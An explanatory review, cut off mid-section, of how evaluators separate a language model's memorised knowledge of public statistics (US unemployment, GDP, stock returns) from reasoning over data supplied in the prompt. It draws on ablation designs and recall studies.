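# Separating memorised knowledge from reasoning over supplied data in benchmarks built on public statistics

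## Reading supplied data and recalling published figures

A large language model is a program that produces text from patterns it learned from an enormous body of training text. Researchers compare such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks ask questions about real public data included in the prompt, such as an unemployment series, a trade table or a chart. The supplied data is any table, series, chart or document in the prompt for the model to use. Benchmark designers usually want to measure in-context reasoning, which means deriving the answer from the supplied data, so that the answer changes correctly when the data change. But models also have parametric memory, which is whatever they retain from training and can use without seeing it in the prompt. Official statistics appear throughout the training text, so a model may answer correctly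 without using the supplied data.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces the official monthly US unemployment rate. One version of its table runs from November 2005 to November 2025 and has 241 rows, with October 2025 blank. A tester could put this table in a prompt and ask in which month the rate rose most from the month before.

One way for the model to answer is to compare each month with the next in the supplied data, which takes 238 comparisons after excluding the blank. The largest jump is from 4.4 percent in March 2020 to 14.8 percent in April 2020, so the answer is April 2020.

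A model can also answer from memory. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2020), the press release for that month, described the April rise as the largest one-month increase in a series going back to January 1948. ABA Banking Journal, a trade publication for bankers, repeated the claim in nearly the same words. A model that retains any of this coverage can answer "April 2020" without using the table, and a grader sees the same answer either way.

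A small change to the question makes reading the table and recalling the press release give different answers. If the question asks by how many points the rate rose, the table gives 14.8 − 4.4 = 10.4. The press release gave 14.7 percent, up 10.3 points, before BLS revised the April figure. (Economists call a series as it stood on a given date a vintage.) A model that answers 10.3 with the newer table in its prompt has probably recalled the news. This difference is a matter of luck, because for most questions reading and recall give the same number. The release and the current table both list eight unemployment rates for April 2020, covering the total and seven demographic groups, and five of the eight are identical.

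### Why public statistics are exposed to recall

The same figures appear in many places. FRED, a free database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, carries the BLS series on its page *Unemployment Rate (UNRATE)*, which lists dated values under that short name and the original BLS code. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Legal Notices, Information and Disclaimers*, FRED holds more than 800,000 series from over 100 sources, and users may put its graphs in blog posts, lessons and presentations. The same unemployment rates appear in the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *United States Labor Force Statistics* (2026) and, in print, in the Economic Report of the President's *Civilian unemployment rate, 1978–2024* (2025). Tebrake's slides for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (2025), list twenty places where a user might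 look for growth and inflation figures for the G7 countries.

The copies also use the same labels. "US unemployment rate, April 2020" identifies one number, or at most one per vintage, and every page that repeats the number repeats the label beside it. News stories also place the pair in text about layoffs and lockdowns. This repetition and context make the figures very well suited to memorisation.

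Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly which pages went into a given model. In the Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025), however, a working group confirms that generative models train on a large body of public data, including many of the department's own resources. Some publishers object to this use. For example, the St. Louis Fed's *We’ve Updated Our Terms of Use* (2024) told FRED users that they may not use FRED content to train AI. That may keep later copies of FRED out of some training sets, but developers can still get the same numbers from other sites or from data they collected earlier.

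Models recall facts that are common in their training data better than rare ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Across 16 of the models, model size and the topic's frequency in training data together explained 60 percent of the variation in recall. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models answer factual questions about an entity more accurately the more often it appears in the training text. Neither study covers economic series, though there is no obvious reason why a monthly unemployment rate should behave differently from other facts. The literature review in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), which tests models on estimating economic indicators before their official release, also treats widely reported facts as ones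 a model can reproduce.

A model may have seen a published figure in training and still fail to recall it exactly. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, found that off-the-shelf chatbots often return official figures that look reasonable but are wrong. In Tebrake's earlier slides, one prompt produced a government debt figure of 117.1 where the IMF's own October 2024 data had 123.256. Most of the chatbots in a British trial gave the wrong figure for the UK's gross domestic product in 1973, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*. The experimenters chose that year because they assumed only a few statistical websites would carry the number. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a model has memorised a public table and has to test whether it has, for instance by asking for the unemployment rates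 with no table in the prompt.

### Three uses of memory

"The model used its memory" can mean at least three things, and they call for different responses.

In the simplest kind of recall, the model has memorised the specific answer, such as "April 2020, largest increase on record" or the rate itself, and reproduces it. People usually mean this when they say that a benchmark has leaked into the training data.

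General knowledge differs from recalled figures because it doesn't contain the answer to a question about April 2020, but a model could hardly make sense of the table without it. This includes knowing that unemployment tends to rise in recessions, that a rise from 4 percent to 5 percent is one percentage point but a 25 percent increase, and that "seasonally adjusted" means statisticians have removed the regular yearly pattern.

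Familiarity may have a subtler effect, in which a model reasons better over material about entities it has seen in training, even where it does not recall the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the real people, companies, numbers and dates in documents with invented ones. Accuracy fell, although the wrong answers seldom matched the original facts. It is not yet known why familiarity should help. With an unemployment table, a model might handle the numbers more reliably when they are labelled "United States, 2020" than when the same numbers are labelled with an invented country.

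Whether to exclude recall or the familiarity effect depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model can answer questions about the bank's own unpublished loan data. That data isn't in the training text, so a score that rests on recalled answers is no guide to how well the model will do, and the bank should exclude recall. It should also measure the familiarity effect, since its internal categories will be unfamiliar to the model. If the claim is only that a chatbot gives the public correct, current unemployment figures, recall is fine.

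General knowledge is usually worth keeping, because it is unclear what reading a table would involve without background knowledge such as what a recession is. In *SynthWorlds*, which also swaps real names for invented ones, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) distinguish factual knowledge about named entities from domain-general knowledge. The swap makes factual knowledge useless, such as the years of Barack Obama's presidency, but they deliberately keep arithmetic, physical laws and the idea of an election as part of the reasoning.

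That line is sensible, but economic questions blur it. "Unemployment rises in recessions" is general and "US unemployment jumped in April 2020" is specific, but "US unemployment rarely goes above 10 percent" falls somewhere in between. *EconCausal* (2025) ran into this problem when testing models on cause and effect in economics. Each question gives a context, a treatment and an outcome, and the model must give the direction of the effect. To check for memorisation, *EconCausal* also asked 19 models to identify the research paper behind each of 68 questions. Closed-source models named the title, an author and the journal all correctly 22.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.6 percent for open-source models, and naming the paper had no consistent link with getting the question right. Even so, the paper concedes that a model that cannot name a study may still have absorbed its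 finding. In that case, general knowledge of economics is nearly the same thing as recall of the answer.

Even legitimate use of general knowledge can make a question useless for testing table-reading. For example, asking whether unemployment rose or fell during the 2008–09 recession tests knowledge of economics, because a model that knows unemployment usually rises in recessions can answer correctly without reading the table or recalling any figure.

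### The conditions that tests compare

Researchers run ablations to find out what a score depended on. They remove or change one part of the input and compare the scores. The table below applies the main types of ablation to one question, the size of the rise from March to April 2020. The altered value and the country name are made up.

| Condition | What the prompt contains | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
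| Data as published | The BLS table, unchanged | 10.4 points |
| Removed (no-data test, or closed-book) | The question alone | 10.4 points, from memory, general knowledge or luck |
| Altered (altered-data test) | The table with April 2020 changed from 14.8 to 11.2 | 6.8 points |
| Renamed (renaming test) | The table under the name "Veldania", sometimes with invented numbers and dates too | 10.4 points if the numbers stay, otherwise whatever the new ones give |
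| Masked | The real numbers as "Series A, months 1 to 241", with the question about months 173 and 174 | 10.4 points |

Researchers compared recalled answers with answers drawn from supplied text before they applied the method to statistics. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses 400 examples from each of two question sets in which a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. It first gets the model's own answer without the passage, then compares it with the answer that the passage supports. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) does something similar with capital cities. It sorts answers into memorised ones and ones taken from the prompt, and relates both to how common the country's name is in ordinary text.

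Each condition has a different weakness. Removing the table takes away the column headings and neighbouring values as well as the answer, and some models may decline to guess without data. Masking leaves the informative numbers in place, and a jump from 4.4 to 14.8 is almost enough to identify the series. Altering the data works only if it changes the answer, which is easy to get wrong. If April is changed to 11.2, April 2020 still has the largest rise, so a recalled answer would still be marked correct. The evaluator would have to lower April to something like 5.0, which moves the largest rise to May.

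### A worked example with 100 questions

All the numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark has 100 questions about an unemployment table, and the model must answer each one with a number. It gets 90 right with the table in the prompt and 60 right without it.

Of the 90 questions the model got right with the table, at most 60 can be ones it also gets right without it, so at least 30 were right only with the table. That number could be as high as 40 if the model got all 10 questions it missed with the table right without it. The two totals can't narrow this range, but comparing the results question by question would give the exact number.

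So the model needed the table for at least 30 of its right answers, assuming that it made a proper attempt in the no-data test and that its answers are stable across repeated runs. It may not have read all of these answers off the table, because a heading or a nearby value might have helped it recall a figure that it couldn't recall from the question alone.

Up to 60 of the right answers could have been recalled, but the two scores don't determine how many were. The model may have recalled all 60 without using the table for them, or it may have read all 90 answers from the table even though it could have recalled 60 of them. The difference of 30 is therefore not a "reasoning score", and the ratio of 60 to 90 doesn't show that two-thirds of the performance is memorisation.

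A model may remember published figures without using them in its forecasts. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes a system that forecasts a well-known index of US consumer confidence by simulating consumers with a language model. When asked directly, the underlying model could give the level of the index to within 2.2 points on average, even from inputs with the dates removed. Forecasts that drew on this memory should have shared its errors, but the researchers found no significant sign that they did. Such forecasts should also have had a larger advantage where the model could recall the index. Yet among the months with the largest moves, the system beat a simple no-change forecast by 1.63 points where the model could not recall the index and by only 0.17 points where it could.

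The evaluator then alters the values so that every correct answer differs from the published figure, and runs the 100 questions again. 80 answers match the altered table, 7 repeat the published figure, and 13 are wrong in some other way.

The model could not have produced the 80 correct answers on the altered data by recalling the published figures, so it must have used the numbers in the prompt. The altered-data test therefore shows that the model can work from the table on 80 questions, whereas the no-data test could establish only that the table mattered for 30.

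The 7 are stale answers, meaning wrong answers on altered data that repeat the answer for the original data. They are direct evidence that the model used memorised figures instead of the supplied data, since seven answers are unlikely to match published figures to one decimal place by chance. They should also fall mostly among the 60 questions that the model could answer with no table, which is worth checking. The stale-answer rate depends on the denominator. It is 7 percent of all answers but 35 percent of the 20 wrong ones, and Tighidet and colleagues report their equivalent figure as a share of wrong answers.

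Some of the other 13 errors will be misread rows or subtraction mistakes, which probably account for most of the 10 errors on the original table too. Others may be recalled figures that the scoring misses. If the scorer counts only 10.4 as the published figure, an answer of 10.3 recalled from the 2020 press release is included in the 13. The Economic Report of the President and the current BLS table also give different figures for July 2024 (4.3 and 4.2), so the scorer needs a list of vintages for each figure.

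The fall from 90 to 80 means that at least ten questions went from right to wrong, but it doesn't show how many answers the model had recalled. Recall may have been making up for poor reading on some of those questions. But altered tables can also be harder to read, because the new values may look implausible or a total may no longer match its parts. Nor can we tell from the 80 correct answers how the model answered in the first run, since it might recall an answer whenever memory and table agree and use the table only when they conflict. This uncertainty matters a good deal to anyone who wants to explain the original 90, but hardly matters to the bank with the unpublished loan data, which needs to know whether the model can read a table.

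### Guessing among four options

Suppose the same 100 questions offer four options each, instead of asking the model to write out its answers. A model with no table and no relevant memory will get about 25 right by guessing, so a score of 25 without the table is no evidence of memorisation.

The usual correction assumes that the model either can answer a question or guesses at random. If it can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Setting that equal to 0.60 gives *k* = (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.47. So a no-data score of 60 suggests about 47 answers from memory and 13 correct guesses. The same calculation reduces the score of 90 with the table to about 87. The corrected gap between the two conditions is 40 questions rather than 30, because guessing adds more to a low score than to a high one.

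Assuming that a model guesses blindly can overstate how much it recalls, because a model that knows roughly how unemployment behaves can rule out an option of 48 percent. If it can always discard two of the four options, its guesses succeed half the time, and a score of 60 implies only (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50, or 20 answers from memory. That is less than half the number implied by blind guessing.

The floor also varies with the question format. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) measures parametric memory with several multiple-choice sets, giving the model only the question and the options. These sets include PIQA, which has two options per question, and CommonsenseQA, which has five. A score of 50 percent is chance on PIQA, but on CommonsenseQA it corresponds to knowing about 38 percent of the answers and guessing the rest. The floor is close to zero for questions with free-form answers,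 and Gu and colleagues put it there for their closed-book questions about invented entities.

Guessing distorts the count of stale answers most. In the altered-data test above, the model got 20 questions wrong. If each question has four options and one of the three wrong ones is the published figure, errors spread evenly over the wrong options would match the published figure between six and seven times. Seven stale answers would then be about what chance alone would produce, although they were good evidence of recall when the model had to write out the number.

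## Recall of official statistics when no data are supplied

The simplest way to test whether a model has memorised a statistic is to give it the series name and date and ask for the number. Two studies have done this at length with official statistics, using models without a search tool. In the earlier study, a 2024 model recalled some series well and others poorly. In the later one, leading models from the first half of 2026 reproduced several series almost exactly.

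### The Federal Reserve study

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. They used four quarterly US series going back to the 1940s: the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation over the previous four quarters, and the annualised growth rates of real GDP and industrial production.

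The researchers asked the model for the value of a named series in a given quarter, after all revisions. They told it to reason step by step and then give a single number, even if it was unsure. They used a second call to a language model to extract the number from the reply. They ran each query ten times and averaged the answers, because the same prompt could produce quite different numbers. Setting the model's randomness to zero hardly reduced this variation. The standard deviation of the answers for GDP growth in a given quarter averaged 0.76 points, compared with 0.79 at the default setting.

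The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for four of the decades. This measure of typical error gives more weight to large misses.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4.37 | 14.66 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

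The model recalled unemployment and consumer prices fairly accurately back to the Second World War, and very accurately from 1990 on. Its GDP figures followed recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. It missed nearly all such swings in industrial production.

The larger errors in the early decades may mean that the model saw fewer figures from that period in training, but the economy was also more volatile then. If the model's answers amount to a smoothed version of each series, its errors would be larger in volatile decades even if it remembered every decade equally well. Errors also grew just before the knowledge cutoff, roughly doubling for most series over the final year. The model has probably read less about those months, because press releases and news stories appear at once, but books and academic papers about a year come out long after it ends.

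Some replies don't look like recall. In their slides, Crane and colleagues reproduce a reply about the first published GDP growth rate for the last quarter of 1945. The model reasons that the war had just ended, that the move to peacetime production usually brings a contraction, and that consumer demand might have softened it. It estimates a range of −2 to −5 percent and answers −3.5. So a roughly correct answer in a no-data test can come from general knowledge, even when the question asks for one specific number. The prompt had told the model to estimate when unsure, and it also gave figures for quarters up to 2027, which could only be forecasts.

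### Two errors in the recalled GDP figures

Agencies revise GDP figures too, sometimes for years after the first release. Crane and colleagues asked separately for the first release and for the fully revised figure, and found that the model blended the two in both cases.

They measured this by treating each answer for 1980 to 2019 as a weighted average of the two published numbers and finding the weights that fitted best. When the query asked for the revised figure, the revised figure got a weight of 59 percent and the first release 41 percent. When it asked for the first release, the first release got 66 percent and the revised figure 34 percent. For example, if GDP growth were 2.0 percent at first release and 3.0 percent after revision, the model would tend to answer about 2.6 percent when asked for the revised figure and about 2.3 percent when asked for the first release.

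This mistake is understandable, since a sentence about GDP growth in a given quarter often doesn't say which vintage it refers to. But it makes tests harder to score, because even a list of every vintage would not include an answer of 2.6 that no agency ever published.

The other error is that the recalled GDP series was much smoother than the real one, which made the researchers suspect that the model was averaging each quarter with its neighbours. If so, its figure for one quarter would contain information about the next, which is a problem for anyone who wants the model to imitate a forecaster of the time.

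To test this, they asked for the first release for a quarter *t* and told the model not to use data from any later quarter. They then calculated two quantities:

- the recall error, *ε*(*t*) = published growth in quarter *t* minus the model's figure
- the next quarter's surprise, *ω*(*t*+1) = published growth in quarter *t*+1 minus the growth that economists had predicted in quarter *t*, according to the Survey of Professional Forecasters

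Economists at the time did not foresee the surprise, so it should be unrelated to the recall error if the model followed the instruction. The researchers regressed the error on the surprise, controlling for the economists' prediction and for growth in quarter *t* and the two quarters before it. For 1990 to 2024, leaving out 2020, the coefficient was −0.16, meaning that when growth in the next quarter beat the prediction by one point, the model's figure for the current quarter was about 0.16 points higher than it would otherwise have been. For 1960 to 1989, the effect was 0.27 points.

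The evidence is suggestive at best, and Crane and colleagues call it preliminary. The relationship disappears without the control variables, and also when the regression covers the whole period from 1960 to 2024. They consider whether the model forecasts better than the economists and so legitimately predicted part of the surprise. But a model that forecasts that well would be unlikely to make errors in recalling the current quarter that the same forecasting ability could correct.

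Data revisions are another possible explanation, and one that is harder to dismiss. The control variables are all first releases, while the model's answers partly reflect revised figures. If quarters whose figures agencies later revise upwards also tend to come before good surprises, mixing first releases with revised figures could produce the same pattern without any averaging across quarters. Information from after the date would still have entered the answer, but through revisions rather than averaging.

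### What was public on a given day

A forecaster can use only figures that have already been published, so Crane and colleagues also tested whether the model could recall when figures were released. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, they told the model to assume it was 5 p.m. and asked for the latest month for which each of 13 monthly indicators was available. They asked each question ten times.

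The model usually recalled the release date to within a few days, and its mistakes were often reasonable. For example, the jobs report for December 2014 came out unusually late, on 9 January 2015. In early January the model was confident that the report was already out, apparently because the usual schedule would have put it on 2 January.

The researchers counted a day as a problem for an indicator if more than half of the answers cited a figure that was not yet public. Each indicator had problems on fewer than 7 percent of days, but the problem days differed between indicators, and at least one of the 13 had a problem on 20.2 percent of days. If each indicator had a problem on only 1.7 percent of days, independently of the others, about 20 percent of days would still have at least one problem (1 − 0.983¹³ ≈ 0.20).

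The opposite mistake, citing an older month when a newer figure was already out, was more common. Crane and colleagues told the model that both mistakes were equally bad. This made it more accurate on construction spending but less accurate on consumer prices, so the new wording mostly replaced one kind of mistake with the other.

They also asked the model to act as a forecaster at past dates and predict the next quarter using only what was known at the time. Its errors were only modestly larger than when it could use everything it remembered, and were similar to or somewhat smaller than those of professional forecasters. Given the other results, the researchers did not attribute this accuracy to forecasting skill.

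These results all come from one model, which was already somewhat outdated when the paper appeared in June 2025. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found higher recall that same year, which Crane and colleagues attribute to differences in models or prompts.

### NumLeak and the leading models of 2026

In *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) ran a similar test on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The main series was the monthly return on the US stock market minus the return on Treasury bills. It comes from the economist Kenneth French's free data library, which finance researchers use constantly. For comparison, Kotawala also used other series from the library, such as the difference between the returns of small and large companies. The standard query named the series and the month and asked for only a signed percentage.

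Kotawala scored the answers in four ways:

- the correlation between the model's answers and the published values
- the average size of the error, in percentage points
- the share of answers within 0.25 points of the published value
- the share with the right sign, meaning that the model knew whether the market rose or fell

A model can do well on one measure of recall without recalling the values accurately. Suppose the true returns in four months were −8, −2, +2 and +6 percent, and a model answered −4, −1, +1 and +3. The correlation would be a perfect 1 and every sign would be right, but the average error would be 2.25 points and no answer would be within 0.25 points. A model that answered +1 every time would get the sign right in more than half of all months, because the stock market rises more often than it falls. Kotawala counts a series as memorised only when a model does well on correlation,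 sign, average error and the share of answers within 0.25 points.

The results below combine three samples of 40 months each, drawn from 1963 to 2022.

| Model | Correlation | Within 0.25 points | Right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 60% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 35% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 48% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | 12% | 73% |

Sonnet has a higher correlation than GPT-5.4 but fewer near-exact answers, so their ranking depends on the measure. The results also depend on which months are sampled. GPT-5.4's correlation was only 0.70 in an earlier sample of 40 months. Haiku's ranged from 0.24 to 0.74 across the three samples, so its combined figure of 0.57 is rather uncertain.

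Kotawala then asked Opus and Sonnet for US unemployment and consumer price inflation, using 30 months between 1980 and 2024 for each series. All four correlations between the models' answers and the official figures were at least 0.995. Every unemployment answer was within 0.25 points of the official figure, but Kotawala points out that this is a weak test because the unemployment rate typically moves by only about 0.1 points a month. A model that gave the previous month's figure would usually pass. Inflation varies more, so the inflation result is more impressive. Opus was within 0.25 points in all 30 months, and Sonnet in 93 percent of the months it answered.

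The Federal Reserve study had already found very good recall of unemployment and recent inflation in a much older model. A change in recall of volatile series would matter more, but the two studies can't be compared directly on this because Kotawala did not test GDP growth or industrial production. The consumer confidence forecasts described earlier provide some further evidence. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, the underlying model, gpt-6-luna, reproduced the University of Michigan's sentiment index from July 2014 to December 2025 with a typical error of 0.09 points when given the dates. The index typically moves by about 4 points a month, so a model could not get this close by remembering only the broad trend.

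Recall of the stock market return did not extend to the rest of French's library. On the related series, no model's answer was within 0.25 points of the published value more than 15 percent of the time. Kotawala takes this as evidence of memorisation, since a model that merely produced plausible returns would not be expected to do well on only one series. The contrast is not total, however, because in the combined samples Opus's answers for the gap between small and large companies correlated at 0.75 with the published values.

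The models also may not have memorised French's file itself. Opus gave the monthly return of the S&P 500, a widely reported share index, to within 0.25 points in all 40 months tested, but scored 68 percent on French's market return in a sample of the same size. The two series have a correlation of 0.99, so Opus may be recalling the S&P 500 return and giving something close to it for French's. This makes the problem worse for benchmark designers, because a model can nearly reproduce the figures in a table it has never seen if it remembers a related series.

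### Invented series and recent months

High accuracy is good evidence of recall only if the same model does not also produce convincing numbers for series that do not exist. Kotawala tested this by asking about five invented series, such as the "Brennan-Iyer mean-reversion premium factor", in the same wording used for the real ones. The three Claude models declined every one of their 180 questions. The five models from other companies gave a number in 295 of 300 cases.

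This difference reflects how companies train their models to handle unfamiliar questions, and is weak evidence of what the models remember. GPT-5.4-nano, for instance, gave a number for every invented series but showed no useful recall of the real market return. The fact that a model answers therefore doesn't show that it has memorised the statistic.

For GPT-5.4, Kotawala could also calculate entropy, because OpenAI's interface reports the probabilities that the model assigns to possible continuations. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is zero when one option has all the probability, and one bit when two options have equal shares. Over the first two tokens of the answer, average entropy was 0.21 bits for the market return, 0.78 for a sibling series that the model recalled poorly, and 1.14 for the invented series. GPT-5.4 answered the invented questions just as readily,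 but its probabilities were much less concentrated on any particular number.

Kotawala also tested the models on 14 months, from January 2025 to February 2026, that were probably too late to be in their training data. Opus answered 57 percent of these questions and Sonnet 21 percent, although both had answered almost every question about earlier months. For the months they did answer, the correlations were still 0.99 and 0.98. The drop in answers is consistent with the models relying on memory. The correlations are weaker evidence, because Sonnet answered for only three months.

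Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded differently in the Federal Reserve study, where it gave figures for years up to 2027. Crane and colleagues had told it in the prompt to estimate when unsure, which may explain the difference.

### Training a small model on invented figures

Kotawala also ran an experiment in which the number of exposures to each figure was known, which is never the case for commercial models. The experiment used Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

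Kotawala generated a series of 480 monthly values for 1980 to 2019 by drawing random numbers with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5. Since the values were random and new, the model could not have known them or worked them out. Kotawala then trained separate copies of the model further on text that mentioned each month and its value 0, 1, 5 or 20 times, with filler to keep the total amount of text equal. Training went through the text eight times, so the model saw a value eight times even if the text mentioned it only once.

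After 20 mentions, the model gave the exact value for all 30 months tested. After 5 mentions, it seemed to have learned nothing. The correlation between its answers and the true values averaged 0.04 over four training runs, which is no better than chance.

The results were very different when Kotawala tested which of five candidate values the same models assigned the highest probability, instead of asking them for the value. The candidates were the true value, the true value with its sign reversed, the value for an adjacent month, a value from another invented series, and a random number. Random choice would put the true value first 20 percent of the time. The models ranked it first 10 percent of the time with no mentions and 13 percent with one, but 67 percent with five and 93 percent with twenty. In the best run with five mentions, the true value ranked first in 29 of 30 months, although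 the model wrote it out in only 5.

These results are compatible because the two tests compare the true value with different alternatives. Suppose a model gives a probability of 3 percent to the true value, 2 percent to the adjacent month's value and 4 percent to a number outside the five candidates. It will write the number with 4 percent and be wrong, even though the true value ranks first among the candidates. Asking several times may not help, because a value with a probability of 3 percent appears only about once in 33 attempts and nothing identifies it as correct.

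When the true value did not rank first, the value for an adjacent month usually did. The model had learned the numbers but did not always match them to the right month. Crane and colleagues suspected something similar in their GDP figures, although they were looking at averaging rather than swapped values.

The experiment shows that training on dates and values is enough to create this kind of memory. As Kotawala acknowledges, it does not show how commercial models acquired theirs, because training a small model on a single series is very different from training a large one on much of the internet. It also suggests that tests like the ones above can miss some memory. Anthropic does not reveal these probabilities, so evaluators can only ask its models for answers. How much memory this misses is unknown, although in the experiment it missed none at 20 mentions.

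### Why a failed answer does not rule out memory

The same gap appears with real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and either let it continue or asked a question at that point. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two wordings in each direction. For the fact that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, a model had to answer both where Oasis first played and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

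The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 percent. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either storage task, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. But rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least popular. It directly recalled 85 percent of the stored popular facts but only 63 percent of the stored rare ones.

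Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a more extreme case in three smaller open models. They collected 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a simple classifier to judge the answers from the model's internal activity. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This shows that the model contains information about the answer. It is less clear whether that information could influence a benchmark score, since the classifier read it from activity that an ordinary user never sees.

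Measured recall also depends on the form of the question. The monthly market returns that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual returns, but when Kotawala named two months and asked which had the higher return, the model was right only 52.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. A test made only of such comparisons would have found no sign that the model remembered the returns.

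Asking Sonnet to think step by step also worsened its recall, lowering the correlation from 0.98 to 0.78. Crane and colleagues used a step-by-step instruction in all of their main queries, so they may have underestimated how much their model had memorised. However, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped. In models designed to reason before answering, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly. It isn't clear why the results differ, though the Sonnet test prompted a brief chain of reasoning about numbers, while Calderon and colleagues mostly used built-in reasoning about names, places and dates. An evaluator who wants to detect as much memorised knowledge as possible should probably test with and without reasoning.

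A model can recall the right information and still score poorly. When Kotawala asked Opus for average monthly temperatures in the United States, the correlation between its answers and the official figures was only 0.45. But four of the 30 answers were small numbers, such as −1.4, that looked like differences from the long-run average. The same agency also publishes its data in that form. Without those four answers, the correlation was 0.995.

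These findings suggest that failing the no-data test is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems. If a model gives the unemployment figure for April 2020 correctly with the table but not without it, it may still have relied on memory the first time. The table's headings and nearby values may have prompted it to recall the figure, much as the Wikipedia passages did. None of these studies tested this with statistical tables, so it remains a plausible guess.

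### From recall to use

As in the earlier example with 100 questions, recalling a statistic shows that a model could have answered from memory, but not that it did. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) draws the same distinction for economic forecasting.

Kotawala tried to get closer to actual use by asking about investor sentiment instead of returns. The prompt named a month and asked how investors felt about US shares at the time, on a scale from −1 to +1. Across 77 months, Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with actual market returns. Kotawala then subtracted the part of each score that could be predicted from the returns Sonnet had recalled for the same months, and the remainder had a correlation of only 0.02 with actual returns. For Opus, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.02.

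This looks like strong evidence that the models based their sentiment scores on recalled returns, but almost any score would have given the same result. Sonnet's recalled returns are nearly identical to the actual ones, so subtracting what the recalled returns predict is almost the same as subtracting what the actual returns predict. Imagine a survey of real investors, taken at the time, whose results also had a correlation of 0.74 with returns. No language model had any part in it. If the recalled returns have a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones, and Sonnet's recall errors are unrelated to the survey, the correlation after the subtraction would be

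(0.74 − 0.74 × 0.98²) / √(1 − (0.74 × 0.98)²) ≈ 0.04

So the method would attribute nearly all of the survey's connection with the market to Sonnet's memory, which is impossible.

Kotawala's check on older data supports the same conclusion. For months between 1926 and 1965, Sonnet recalled returns poorly, with a correlation of about 0.3, but its sentiment scores rose with actual returns almost as steeply as in the later period. Kotawala attributes this to the model having learned the general history of the time, such as the Great Depression and the Second World War, so that it does not need the monthly figures. The prompt contained only a month, so the scores in both periods must have come from some kind of memory. The experiment can't show whether a model given the real series would use it or rely on memory, and Kotawala leaves that question open.

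Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, had Llama-3.3-70B predict the next day's share price movement from a news headline. Separately, they gave it only the company and the date and asked whether the share price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. They measured recall as the total probability that the model gave to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99 percent without a headline.

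The model's predictions were more accurate where this measure was high, as would be expected if it used its memory when it read the headlines. On average, a one-step improvement in the model's reading of a headline went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher, and a rise of one standard deviation in recall added another 0.067 points to that difference. For dates after the model's training ended, the link between recall and accuracy was no longer statistically significant.

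A link of this kind could also arise if the model has learned more about some subjects than others. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) compared four models on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Models that better recalled the outcomes of similar past events also made forecasts closer to the market price for events that had not happened yet. The models could not have memorised those future outcomes, so better recall must have come with some other advantage, such as more training text on the subject.

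The results after the training cutoff support Gao and colleagues against this objection, because general knowledge of a company should still be useful in the following year. But this support is limited because the recall measure fell almost to zero after the cutoff, which left very little variation in recall to compare with accuracy.

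## Question sets that can be answered with the data removed

Kotawala and the Federal Reserve researchers asked models for statistics directly. A no-data test can also reuse a benchmark's own questions, so it needs no new material. A high score means that the questions can be answered without the data, but it doesn't show that the model has memorised anything, and in one well-known case there was nothing to memorise.

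### What-if questions about one series

Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, began with a condition that a fair question about a series should meet. If *x* is the series, *Q* the question and *A* the right answer, then

*p*(*A* | *x*, *Q*) ≫ *p*(*A* | *Q*)

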